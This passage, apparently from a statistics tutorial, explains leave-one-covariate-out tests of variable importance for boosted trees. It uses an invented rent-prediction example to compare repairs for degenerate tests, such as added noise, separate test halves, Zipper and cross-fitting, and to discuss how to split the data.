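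All tuning must use only the training part. Boosting programs often choose the number of trees by early stopping, which means adding trees until the loss on a validation set starts to rise. If the test part is also the validation set, the models depend on the test cases and the differences are no longer independent draws. The agency should instead take the validation flats from the training part. In the experiments in *Lassoed Tree Boosting*, Schuler, Li and van der Laan (2022) set aside 10% of each dataset for testing, then used 20% of the remainder to choose the number and depth of the trees.

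The reduced model needs its own tuning. The number of trees that works best for the full model may be wrong without the input, and the extra error from that poor setting would then inflate the input's measured importance. Lei and colleagues choose the lasso penalty again for every input they leave out, and Rinaldo and colleagues likewise rerun the whole selection procedure.

### The cost of refitting

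*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) describes LOCO as refitting the full model once without each input, so testing p inputs one at a time takes p + 1 fits. Schuler and colleagues took about 10 seconds to fit and tune a standard boosted model on a dataset with 280 inputs, so all 281 fits would take about 46 minutes. On a dataset of similar length with 384 inputs, one model took 51 minutes, so 385 fits would take almost two weeks if run one after another. The fits don't depend on each other, so several computers can share them, and testing inputs in groups requires fewer fits.

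Testing many inputs also raises the chance of a false finding. Lei and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of inputs tested. If the agency tests all three of its inputs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.017, so the p-value of 0.029 for distance is no longer significant.

Each reduced model can be trained starting from the full model, which takes less computation than training it from scratch. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) reports that this method matches the precision of full retraining, although its theory for boosted trees covers only a simplified tree algorithm. The sample-splitting test remains valid with this shortcut because it works for any two models fixed in advance. But θ then refers to the shortcut model, so if that model has not fully adapted to the removal of the input, the input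 will look more important than it would after a complete refit.

### From two fitted models to the population

The agency may want to know about rents, not about two ensembles. The population target of Williamson and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, R(g*) − R(f*), is related to the gap between the fitted models by

θ = [R(g*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĝ) − R(g*)] − [R(f̂) − R(f*)].

The last two brackets are excess risks, the amounts by which the fitted models' risks exceed those of the best predictors. If they are equal, they cancel. Otherwise, the test measures their difference as well as the input's importance in the population. In the invented example, suppose the excess risk is 0.030 for the reduced ensemble and 0.022 for the full one. Then 0.008 of the observed 0.012 comes from the difference in how well the two ensembles learned, and the remaining 0.004 is smaller than the standard error of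 0.0063.

Trees can produce such a gap even when the population importance is zero. Suppose rents depend on floor area per room, and the table has columns for area, rooms and area per room. The best predictor doesn't need the last column, because it can be calculated from the other two. An ensemble without that column has to approximate the division with many splits on area and rooms, so an ensemble with it may well predict better. A significant result would then correctly indicate a difference between the two ensembles, but it would be wrong to infer that the column's population importance is above zero.

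Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the difference between the excess risks shrinks at least as fast as n^(−γ) for some γ > 0, and by requiring m to grow more slowly than n^(2γ). They need the second condition because a larger test part shrinks the standard error but not the excess risks. If γ = 1/2, the test part must grow more slowly than the training part, and if γ = 1/4, it must grow more slowly than the square root of the training part's size. The p-values from their Python module, dnn-inference, are for the population hypothesis, so they rely on these conditions.

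Williamson and colleagues require the distance between the fitted model and the best predictor to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The exponent is −1/4 because the best predictor minimizes the risk, and near a minimum a small error in the predictor raises the risk only in proportion to the square of that error. For squared loss, this excess risk is exactly the mean squared distance between the two predictors. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. The standard error of an average over those cases is also 0.01 times the standard deviation of one case. Any faster rate makes the excess risk negligible compared with the sampling error as n grows.

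Their condition is stricter for classification accuracy and for the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). For these measures, their proof requires the largest error at any point to shrink at this rate, not just the average error. Trees are poorly suited to this because if the true probability jumps at some floor area and the ensemble puts its jump slightly to one side, the error between the two jumps stays large however close together they are.

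### Do boosted trees converge fast enough?

Nobody has proved that standard boosted trees meet the n^(−1/4) condition in general. Much of the theory is about optimisation, meaning whether boosting reduces the training loss as far as possible. *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* (2026) gives such results for trees grown one split at a time, as in the libraries CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (2026) proves that the training loss converges for boosting with several outputs, and notes that proving convergence to the best predictor would be more involved.

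Results about the best predictor usually require changing the algorithm. *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) proves that certain honest trees and forests approach the true function as the amount of data grows. Honest trees use separate data to choose the splits and to compute the leaf values, which standard boosting doesn't do. The test also requires the model to approach the true function at a minimum speed, which convergence alone doesn't guarantee.

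Fang, Tan and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*, prove a central limit theorem for the predictions of a modified boosting algorithm and derive a test of input importance from it. Their algorithm averages trees over the rounds instead of adding them up. The proof assumes that the splits don't depend on the outcomes used for the leaf values, and that after some round the tree structures are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Standard boosting chooses every split using the current residuals, so it doesn't guarantee either condition. In their experiments, the modified algorithms performed well even without enforcing these conditions.

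Schuler and colleagues come closest to what the population test needs. They fit an ordinary boosted ensemble, use a lasso to reweight its trees, and repeat this with more trees until the validation error stops improving. They prove that if the total amount by which the true function rises and falls is limited, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3) × (log n)^(2(p−1)/3), which is eventually faster than n^(−1/4). The function may have jumps and depend on all the inputs.

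The guarantee concerns very large samples. With ten inputs and 10,000 cases, the logarithmic factor alone is about 610,000. In the simulation, which had only two inputs, standard boosting appeared to converge at the same n^(−1/3) rate as the modified version, which is more encouraging for ordinary use. On 12 real datasets, the two had almost identical errors. Schuler and colleagues concede that the only reason they can give for the extra lasso step is that it comes with a proof.

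## Why does the basic test break down when an input is irrelevant, and how is it repaired?

When an input is irrelevant, the best predictor with it and the best predictor without it are the same function. As the ensembles trained with and without the input get closer to that function, their predictions converge, and both the differences in their losses and the standard deviation of those differences shrink towards zero. Statisticians call this degeneracy. The z statistic then divides one quantity near zero by another and need not follow a standard normal distribution, so a nominal 5% test can reject a true null hypothesis far more or far less than 5% of the time.

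This is mainly a problem for the population hypothesis of risk invariance. If the letting agency asks only about its two fitted ensembles, it can keep the basic test as long as their predictions differ on a reasonable number of test flats. Boosted trees don't always meet that condition. If the full ensemble never splits on the irrelevant column, and the two ensembles are otherwise identical, every loss difference is zero and z is 0/0. If the extra splits change the predictions for only 10 of 1,000 test flats, only ten loss differences can be nonzero, which is too few for the normal approximation to be credible.

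### Is the mean zero?

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, introduce the problem with an example that has no inputs at all. The outcome Y has variance σ², and the null hypothesis is that its mean μ is zero. The reduced model always predicts 0, while the full model predicts the average of the training part, a. For one test case, the difference in squared loss is

D = Y² − (Y − a)² = 2aY − a².

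Averaging over the test part, whose mean outcome is Ȳ, gives

D̄ = 2aȲ − a².

If μ is not zero, a and Ȳ both approach μ as the data grow, so D̄ approaches μ². The standard deviation of a single difference stays near 2|μ|σ, so the central limit theorem applies as usual.

If μ is zero, a is only noise, with a typical size of σ/√n. Take σ = 1 and n = m = 1,000, and suppose a has its typical size, 0.032. A single difference then has a standard deviation of 0.063, so the standard error of D̄ is 0.002. The expected value of D̄ is −a², or −0.001, which is half a standard error below zero. More data don't help, because the expected value and the standard error shrink by the same factor. With n = m = 4,000, a typical a is 0.016, the standard error is 0.0005 and the expected value is −0.00025, which is still half a standard error below zero.

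The general formula follows from dividing D̄ by its standard error, 2|a|σ/√m:

z = (2aȲ − a²) / (2|a|σ/√m) = ±√m Ȳ/σ − √m |a| / (2σ),

where ± stands for the sign of a. In large samples, √m Ȳ/σ is a standard normal variable, and flipping its sign at random doesn't change that. The training mean a equals σ/√n times another standard normal variable. Writing Z and Z′ for the two, which are independent because they come from different cases,

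z = Z − 0.5 × |Z′| × √(m/n).

The second term is never positive, so the test rejects too rarely. When the test and training parts are the same size (m = n), a nominal 5% test rejects 2.4% of the time. The rate is 3.4% if the test part is a quarter of the size of the training part, and 1.5% if it is four times as large.

In this example an analyst could use the correct distribution of z, since the formula supplies it. Chen and colleagues point out that this is not possible for complicated models. Williamson and colleagues explain that the error from estimating the two best predictors generally shrinks more slowly than 1/n and has an unknown distribution. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe a region between the two cases, using the example of estimating μ² by the square of a sample mean. The estimate is approximately normal when μ is far from zero and follows a scaled chi-squared distribution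 when μ is exactly zero. When μ is small but not zero, it follows neither distribution. They know of no confidence interval that has the right coverage everywhere and is also as short as possible in each case.

### When the bias outweighs the standard error

Dai and colleagues split the statistic into three terms. With the reduced model's loss first, as in the earlier sections, they are

z = T₁ + T₂ + T₃,

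T₁ = (D̄ − θ) / (s/√m),

T₂ = ([R(ĝ) − R(g*)] − [R(f̂) − R(f*)]) / (s/√m),

T₃ = [R(g*) − R(f*)] / (s/√m).

T₁ is the chance variation in the test part, and θ is the true gap in risk between the two fitted models. T₂ is the difference between the models' excess risks, measured in standard errors. Dai and colleagues call it the bias-sd-ratio. T₃ is the signal, which is zero when the input is irrelevant. In the mean example, T₁ is Z and T₂ is −0.5 × |Z′| × √(m/n).

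The p-value is valid only if T₁ is approximately normal and T₂ is negligible. Under the null hypothesis, both conditions can fail because s tends to zero. The central limit theorem may not hold for T₁, and T₂ may grow without limit. For example, if s and the difference in excess risk shrink at the same rate, T₂ grows like √m.

The breakdown is less extreme with squared loss. If the two models' predictions typically differ by δ, then s is proportional to δ, while the excess risks are of the order δ². T₂ is therefore of the order √m × δ, and it disappears only if δ shrinks faster than 1/√m. Suppose δ shrinks like n^(−1/3), the rate that Schuler and colleagues proved for their modified boosting, apart from a logarithmic factor. With m = n, T₂ can then grow like n^(1/6). If s stayed at a fixed positive value instead, T₂ would be of the order √m × δ² and would shrink like n^(−1/6). All the repairs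 below work by keeping the denominator from shrinking toward zero, so that the same bias has less effect.

In the mean example, the reduced model is perfect under the null hypothesis, so all the training error is in the full model. A real reduced model also has training error, and if it is the worse fitted of the two, the test can reject a true null hypothesis too often. Suppose that the true mean is zero and σ = 1, but the reduced model predicts 0.06 and the full model 0.04. Their excess risks are 0.0036 and 0.0016, both less than half a percent of the variance of Y. The loss differences have a standard deviation of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so with 1,000 test cases the standard error is 0.00126 and T₂ is 1.58 on average. A nominal 5% test then rejects 47% of the time. With the same models and 4,000 test cases, it rejects 94% of the time. The test correctly detects that the fitted full model predicts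 better, but this difference comes from training error, and the null hypothesis about the population is still true.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) gives two reasons why the two errors usually don't cancel. Training optimises the two models separately, so they can differ in quality, and a model's typical error depends on how many inputs it has. Williamson and colleagues also warn that using the same test cases for both models leads either to an uncontrolled Type I error or to one that tends to zero, depending on the learners.

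Dai and colleagues demonstrated the inflation in simulations with neural networks. The outcome did not depend on the three inputs under test, and the number of observed inputs grew with the sample. At a nominal level of 5%, the unrepaired test rejected 8.3% of the time with 2,000 cases, 10.9% with 6,000 and 19.3% with 10,000. Collecting more data could therefore increase the rate of false rejections.

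### Adding noise

The repair that Dai and colleagues apply in their main test, and that Rinaldo and colleagues also used, adds a random number to every loss difference:

Dᵢ + ρεᵢ,

where the εᵢ are independent standard normal draws and ρ sets the size of the noise. The variance of a difference rises from s² to about s² + ρ². It can no longer fall below ρ², however similar the two models become. T₂ then vanishes in large samples, provided that the test part doesn't grow too fast relative to the training part.

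The noise has to be large enough to matter. In the agency's invented example, 1,000 test flats had a mean loss difference of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Noise of size 0.01 raises the standard deviation only to 0.20025 and leaves z at 1.90. It gives almost no protection, because the bias is still about as large relative to the standard error as before. With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.54 and z falls to about 0.70, though its exact value depends on the random draw of the noise. The average of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.016, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.012, so two analysts with the same data and models could report quite different p-values.

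To choose ρ, Dai and colleagues create data in which the null hypothesis holds:

1. Shuffle the columns under test, which breaks their link with the outcome.
2. Fit the full and the reduced model on the shuffled training part.
3. Shuffle the test part many times, and compute a p-value each time for every candidate value of ρ, from 0.01 to 1.
4. Take the smallest ρ for which no more than 5% of these p-values are significant.

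The same search can also choose the proportions of the split. Chen and colleagues describe the choice of noise as heuristic, and Verdinelli and Wasserman object to how much computation it requires. Shuffling also breaks the link between the tested columns and the other inputs, and Dai and colleagues themselves criticize permutation tests for this. A noise level that suits the shuffled data may be wrong for the original data, where the columns are correlated.

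In the simulation with three irrelevant inputs, noise of size 1 lowered the rejection rates to between 5.3% and 6.1%. Elsewhere, Dai and colleagues fixed the noise at 0.01 and used small test parts, and the test rejected only 0.4% to 1.0% of the time. Noise also can't compensate for a learner that is too simple. When the outcome came from a network with layers 64 units wide, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 2.5% of the time with fitted networks of the same width, but 6.7% with networks half as wide. Combining the p-values from five random splits raised the rate for the narrower networks to 14.0%.

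### Separate test cases for the two models

Williamson and colleagues start from the observation that only the difference between the two losses degenerates. Each model's own loss keeps varying from case to case, because no model can predict the noise in the outcome. They therefore measure the two models' performance on different cases. With the full model tested on m_A cases and the reduced model on m_B others,

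z = (mean loss of ĝ on B − mean loss of f̂ on A) / √(s_f²/m_A + s_g²/m_B),

where s_f and s_g are the standard deviations of each model's own losses. The two-split test of Dai and colleagues does the same with two equal halves of the test part and adds no noise. Williamson and colleagues name one exception, the extreme case in which all the inputs together have no predictive value.

The analyst can also test whether an input's importance exceeds some minimum β, rather than zero, by subtracting β from the difference in the numerator. Separate cases are still necessary, because the null hypothesis allows an importance of exactly zero.

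The price is the loss of pairing, so the unpredictable variation in rents no longer cancels. If each model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.7, two halves of 500 flats give a standard error of

√(0.49/500 + 0.49/500) = 0.044,

and the same difference of 0.012 gives z = 0.27 instead of 1.90. To get back to 1.90, the agency would need 49,000 test flats, 49 times as many as it has.

A simulation by Dai and colleagues shows a similar gap between their two tests. They generated outcomes from a neural network with 100 inputs, the first five of them irrelevant, and also used neural networks as the learners. The table gives the Type I error when testing the five irrelevant inputs as a group and the power when testing a group of relevant ones.

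| Cases in total | Type I error, added noise | Power, added noise | Type I error, separate halves | Power, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.3% | 79% | 5.0% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 5.0% | 99% | 3.5% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 100% | 4.0% | 77% |

The gap also appeared in real data. Dai and colleagues used 50,000 film reviews to test whether a neural network needed 350 common negative words to recognise a reviewer's opinion. The p-value was 0.0012 with added noise and 0.16 with separate halves. Negative words very likely carry information about whether a review is negative, so the test with separate halves probably missed a real effect.

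### Partly overlapping test cases

Chen and colleagues look for a compromise between testing both models on the same cases and testing them on entirely different ones. Their method, Zipper, gives each model its own set of test cases but lets the two sets overlap. The overlap τ is the share of each set that the other set also contains. At τ = 0 the sets are separate, and at τ = 1 they are identical and the degeneracy returns. For any fixed τ below 1, each set has m/(2 − τ) cases and the statistic is

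z = √(m/(2 − τ)) × (mean loss of ĝ on B − mean loss of f̂ on A) / √((1 − τ)(s_f² + s_g²)).

With 1,000 test flats and an overlap of 0.9, each ensemble predicts 909 flats. They share 818 of these, and each has 91 to itself. If the input is irrelevant and the ensembles have learned well, their losses on the shared flats almost cancel. The variance then comes from the flats that they don't share, and 91 on each side are enough for a normal approximation. In the example, z is

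30.15 × 0.012 / √(0.1 × 0.98) = 1.16,

which lies between the 0.27 of separate halves and the 1.90 of the basic test.

Chen and colleagues recommend an overlap that leaves about 50 unshared cases on each side but never exceeds 0.9. They use the method with cross-fitting, in which each case is used in turn for training and testing, so every case counts towards m. Their theory requires the learner to converge faster than n^(−1/4), as does that of Williamson and colleagues.

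The denominator contains only the variance that would remain if the two models were identical. It omits a term equal to τ times the variance of the paired differences. Chen and colleagues count this omission as an advantage because it increases power when the input is relevant, and they add the term back for confidence intervals. But two fitted ensembles are never quite identical in a finite sample, even when the input is irrelevant. In the agency's example, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the true standard deviation of z is 1.17 instead of 1. If the input were irrelevant and the ensembles differed this much through training error alone, a nominal 5% test would reject about 8% of the time, even without any bias from T₂.

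### A wider standard error

Verdinelli and Wasserman leave the estimate alone and enlarge its standard error, se, to

√(se² + c²/n),

where n is the number of cases behind the estimate and c is a constant. They print c as the square of the variance of Y. Since a squared loss has the same units as a variance, the variance itself is probably what they mean, and they say that other constants would also do.

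They regard the other methods as basically the same as theirs, because adding noise or splitting the test cases also widens the confidence interval by an amount of order 1/√n. Their version needs no random numbers, permutations or further split. It is especially close to the method that adds noise. If c = ρ and the number of test cases replaces n, the two standard errors are equal, but the estimate in their version contains no added noise.

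The test is therefore conservative. If the input is irrelevant, the enlarged standard error greatly overstates how much the estimate varies, and the Type I error tends to zero instead of 5%. How much power the test loses depends on c. If rents have a standard deviation of 200 euros, their variance is 4 in the example's units of squared hundreds of euros. With c = 4, the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.127 and z falls to 0.09. On a breast cancer dataset, Reyero Lobo and colleagues made no discoveries with tests that used this kind of correction.

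### What the repairs cost the agency

The next table compares the methods on the invented example. Its last column gives the probability that a nominal 5% test would wrongly reject risk invariance. This assumes that the distance to the station is irrelevant in the population but that the reduced ensemble's excess risk is 0.008 higher than the full ensemble's, the illustrative gap from the previous section.

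| Test | Standard error | z | p-value | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.0063 | 1.90 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Noise of size 0.01 | 0.0063 | 1.90 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Noise of size 0.5 | 0.0170 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 12% |
| Separate halves | 0.0443 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 7% |
| Zipper, overlap 0.9 | 0.0104 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Wider standard error, c = 4 | 0.1266 | 0.09 | 0.46 | almost 0% |

The rows with noise do not account for random variation in z. No repair removes the gap of 0.008. Each makes both the gap and any real effect smaller relative to the standard error. Among the repairs that noticeably change the result, Zipper shrinks them the least, so it retains the most power but also remains the most exposed to a badly fitted reduced model.

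### How the repairs performed when the truth was known

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 500 simulated cases with either 5 or 1,000 inputs, and tested the first two inputs together. The outcome was either numerical, with normal noise, or yes/no. They fitted ordinary regression models with 5 inputs and the lasso with 1,000. The table shows how often each nominal 5% test rejected in 1,000 runs when the two inputs were irrelevant.

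| Test | Numerical, 5 inputs | Numerical, 1,000 inputs | Yes/no, 5 inputs | Yes/no, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases for both models | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| Added noise, Dai and colleagues | 10.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% | 38.6% |
| Separate halves, Dai and colleagues | 4.6% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Separate cases, Williamson and colleagues | 5.1% | 6.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Zipper, Chen and colleagues | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

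The first row is a cross-fitted version of the basic test, which Williamson and colleagues recommend only for inputs that have some importance. Here it rejects too rarely in some cases and too often in others. With 5 inputs, as in the mean example, the full regression tends to do slightly worse than the reduced one because it has two unnecessary coefficients to estimate. The lasso results probably arise because the two fits select different inputs and shrink them by different amounts, so either fit can predict better by chance. Separately tuned boosted ensembles probably behave more like the lasso in this respect.

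The results for added noise contradict those of Dai and colleagues, whose Type I errors were mostly close to 5%. Chen and colleagues blame the choice of noise level. The studies also differ in their learners and sample sizes; Dai and colleagues used at least 2,000 cases. Whatever the reason, an analyst can't rely on the method without checking it on data that resemble the real data.

Zipper had much more power than the tests with separate cases. When the two tested inputs had coefficients of 1, compared with 5 for the other relevant inputs, and there were 5 inputs and a numerical outcome, the three tests detected them at these rates:

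| Cases | Zipper | Separate cases (Williamson) | Separate halves (Dai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 44.1% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 13.9% | 14.9% |

Zipper's advantage nearly vanished in the hardest setting, with 1,000 cases and 1,000 inputs, where its power was 10.4%, compared with 7.7% and 5.6% for the other two.

A large overlap can raise the Type I error. Chen and colleagues also ran the lasso simulations with fixed overlaps, and for the yes/no outcome the Type I error was 5.6% at an overlap of 0.8, 9.5% at 0.9 and 20.9% at 0.99. Their rule gives 0.89 for 500 cases, close to where the error starts to rise. An analyst with many inputs might prefer 0.8. At that overlap, the test lost little power in these simulations and still detected inputs with larger coefficients in at least 98% of the runs.

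Reyero Lobo and colleagues are less favourable to separate test cases. They simulated a linear relation with 100 correlated inputs, a quarter of them relevant. The test of Williamson and colleagues had little power, and it was the only one in the comparison that didn't keep the Type I error at 5% unless the sample was large. They argue that the extra split increases bias as well as variability. Their Type I error result conflicts with the rates of 3.9% to 6.2% that Chen and colleagues found for the same test, though Chen and colleagues used fewer relevant inputs and weaker correlations.

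None of these simulations with known Type I errors used boosted trees. The nearest evidence from Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) comes from random forests fitted to the body measurements of 252 men to predict body fat percentage. They tested ten measurements one at a time, taking age, weight and height into account, and lowered the significance threshold to 0.005 to allow for the ten tests. With Zipper, both the abdomen (p about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) and the hips (p = 0.0004) were significant. With separate cases, only the abdomen was significant, with a p-value of 0.0009 compared with 0.29 for the hips.

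Chen and colleagues find their result plausible because a published index of body fat adds the waist and hip measurements and divides by height. But nobody knows which of the ten measurements are irrelevant, so the example can't show whether Zipper controls false findings when used with forests. Zipper also didn't always give the smaller p-value. For both the chest and the thigh, it gave 0.10, while the test with separate cases gave 0.01.

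## How should the data be split, and what if the answer depends on the split?

More training data reduces bias by bringing both ensembles closer to the best possible predictors, while more test data reduces the noise in the average loss difference. If the letting agency asks only about its two fitted ensembles, the test is valid for any split, and the split affects only the quality of the models and the power of the test. If it asks about the population, the split also affects the Type I error, because a test with more test data is more likely to reject merely because the ensembles' excess risks differ.

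Suppose the agency has 10,000 flats and tests the distance to the station, which is in fact irrelevant. To avoid degeneracy, the agency adds noise of size 0.5 to each loss difference, which gives the differences a standard deviation of 0.54. With 5,000 training flats, the reduced ensemble's excess risk is 0.008 higher than the full ensemble's, and this gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training flats. The table uses these invented numbers, and its last column shows the smallest true effect that the test would detect with 80% power if there were no bias.

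| Training flats | Test flats | Bias in standard errors | False rejections | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 2.45 | 79% | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.05 | 28% | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 12% | 0.030 |
| 8,688 | 1,312 | 0.37 | 10% | 0.037 |

Dai and colleagues require m to grow more slowly than n^(2γ). Here the gap shrinks with γ = 2/3, so any fixed proportions meet the condition, even those in the first row. But meeting it doesn't guarantee that the bias is small at 10,000 flats. With fixed proportions, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many flats.

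Nobody knows γ for a tuned boosted ensemble. Dai and colleagues quote a general rate of n^(−ξ/(2ξ+d)) for nonparametric regression, where d is the number of inputs and ξ is the unknown smoothness of the true function. Tuning makes the rate even harder to determine, because the depth and number of trees change with the data. Training on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 flats and measuring how the loss difference shrinks wouldn't give the agency a reliable estimate of γ. That difference is the sum of the input's real importance and the gap in excess risk, and a few points are too few to separate the two.

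### Two rules for choosing the proportions

The log-ratio rule of Dai and colleagues works without knowing γ. It sets

m = c × log n, with c = N₀ / (2 log(N₀/2)) and n + m = N,

where N is the total number of cases and N₀ is the smallest dataset on which the analyst would run the test. A logarithm grows more slowly than any power of n, so the condition holds for every γ above zero. With N₀ = 2,000, c is about 145. A dataset of 2,000 cases then gives 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and a dataset of 100,000 gives 98,336 and 1,664.

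The rule greatly reduces power in large datasets. The smallest detectable effect is proportional to 1/√m if the standard deviation of the differences stays the same. With fifty times the data, m grows only from 1,000 to 1,664, so that effect shrinks by only about 22%, since √(1,000/1,664) is 0.775. With an even split, it would shrink by 86%.

The alternative is an adaptive rule, which uses the same search on shuffled data that sets the noise level. It tries training shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and picks the smallest that keeps the proportion of significant results at or below 5%, which leaves as much data as possible for testing. In neural network simulations by Dai and colleagues with 10,000 cases, the adaptive rule had 89% power for a group that mixed relevant and irrelevant inputs, compared with 45% for the log-ratio rule. The adaptive rule took 66 seconds and the log-ratio rule took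 12.

The search fits the models only once for each candidate split, so all the p-values for that split come from the same two models. Their spread doesn't show how much the result would vary with other training parts. Boosted trees are fast enough to refit on several shuffled training parts, which would be a better check.

### Why two random splits can disagree

A new random split changes both the ensembles and the flats used to test them. In a simple model from *Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2023), each split gives a z statistic that is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the statistics from any two splits of the same data have correlation ρ. If a single test at the 5% level has 50% power, two splits give different results a third of the time when ρ is 0.5 and 44% of the time when ρ is 0.2. Disagreement is less common when the effect is very weak or very strong.

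Dai and colleagues found large differences in real data between the p-value from one split and the p-value from five splits combined. When they tested whether a neural network needed the region of the right lung to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, the p-value rose from 0.021 with one split to 0.075 with five. For common positive words in film reviews, it fell from 0.029 to 0.000025.

An analyst who tries five splits and reports the smallest p-value can have a Type I error rate of up to 25%. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this selection, but the test result still depends on the seed.

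### Combining the p-values

A valid combination has to allow for any dependence between the splits. Suppose the analyst has U p-values, each of them valid. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number at or below a threshold t is at most U × t, so by Markov's inequality the probability that q or more of them are that small is at most U × t / q. The combined p-value is therefore

(U/q) × (the q-th smallest p-value),

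with a maximum of 1. The analyst has to fix q in advance. Hommel's rule instead takes the best result over all q and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/U to pay for the choice.

Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.30. The median rule, with q = 3, gives 5/3 × 0.04 = 0.067. For Hommel's rule, the smallest value over all q is 0.05, and multiplying it by 2.28 gives 0.114. Another valid rule doubles the average p-value, which gives 0.228. None of these combined values is significant at the 5% level, although three of the five individual p-values are.

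Guo and Shah point out that such rules can have less power than a single split because they guard against the worst possible dependence. In simulations by Dai and colleagues with 6,000 cases and the mixed group of inputs, combining five splits raised the power of the test with added noise from 61% to 86%, but lowered the power of the test with separate halves from 18% to 10%.

Combining invalid p-values doesn't make them valid. Dai and colleagues report that Bonferroni's rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by U, failed to control the Type I error in their simulations. The inequality above shows that this can't happen with valid p-values, so the individual p-values were presumably too small. If the reduced model fits worse than the full one in every split, the errors all go in the same direction.

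### Cross-fitting

With cross-fitting, the agency could divide its 10,000 flats into five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. Each pair of ensembles trains on 8,000 flats, but all 10,000 provide a loss difference. If those differences were independent, the standard error would be smaller by a factor of 2.2 than with a single test part of 2,000. The agency needs five times as many fits as with a single split, and the estimate describes the average gap over five pairs of ensembles, not any one model the agency might use.

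The differences are not independent, however. Any two of the training sets share 6,000 flats, and every flat helps to train the ensembles that predict the flats in other folds. Guo and Shah use an example from Kim and Ramdas to show what this can do. In its simplest form, an analyst tests whether an average is zero by using one half of the data to guess its sign and the other half to test in that direction. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the standardised means of the two halves, which are independent standard normal variables under the null hypothesis. The test statistic is Z₂ times the sign of Z₁, and swapping the halves gives Z₁ times the sign of Z₂. Each is standard normal, but their average is

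±(|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / 2,

with a plus if the halves agree on the sign and a minus if they don't. This average is rarely close to zero, so it isn't normal. An analyst who treats the two statistics as independent will reject a true null hypothesis 9.5% of the time at a nominal 5%. One who compares their average with the usual threshold of 1.645 will reject only 2.0% of the time.

The cross-fitted tests of Williamson et al. and Chen et al. avoid this problem in large samples. Their statistics include some test cases that only one of the two models predicts, and the noise in the outcomes of those cases outweighs the dependence between folds if the learner converges fast enough. Guo and Shah warn that correlated folds can still make confidence intervals too narrow in small samples.

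### Learning the dependence from subsamples

Guo and Shah's own method estimates the dependence between splits instead of assuming the worst:

1. Compute the z statistic for several random splits of the full dataset, and average the results.
2. Draw many subsamples of N/log N cases each, and compute the same number of z statistics on each subsample.
3. Pool all the subsample statistics, rank them, and replace each with the standard normal value for its rank.
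4. Average the replaced values within each subsample. The p-value is the share of these averages that exceed the average from step 1.

When the input is relevant, the subsample statistics tend to be positive, so without the replacement in step 3 they would make the critical value too high and reduce the test's power. Ranking restores their standard normal distribution but keeps the dependence between splits of the same subsample. Guo and Shah prove that the Type I error approaches the nominal level in large samples if a single split's statistic is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis and the combined statistic converges to a limiting distribution.

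For the agency's 10,000 flats, each subsample has 1,085. With five splits and 900 subsamples, testing one input requires fitting 9,000 small ensembles. The method also can't detect a bias from unequal excess risks, because step 3 imposes a mean of zero on the reference distribution whether or not the original statistics have that mean. It solves the problem of disagreeing splits, but a badly fitted reduced model will still produce false rejections.

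### Minipatch ensembles

Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022) do not use a separate split. Their method, summarised in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026), fits a learner to each of many minipatches, which are small random subsets of both the rows and the columns. It uses the same fitted learners to test every input. The full prediction for a flat is the average over all learners whose minipatch left that flat out. The reduced prediction is the average over those that left out both the flat and the input under test. If each minipatch has 10% of the flats and two of ten columns, about 7,200 out of 10,000 learners qualify for the reduced prediction. Every flat has a loss difference, and the mean and standard error of these differences give a normal confidence interval.

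The number of minipatches is limited mainly by computing time. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), the bound on the error from drawing K minipatches at random is proportional to √(log M / K) for M inputs, so using four times as many minipatches halves it. Their size is more tightly restricted. *iLOCO* (2025), which extends the method to interactions between inputs, assumes that the number of rows in a minipatch grows more slowly than √N. For 10,000 flats, √N is 100, which is too few for a boosted ensemble to learn much from. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) chooses the columns adaptively, using the importance estimates so far, and proves that its intervals still have the right coverage in large samples. The proof assumes, among other things, that earlier rounds did not heavily sample the least important input.

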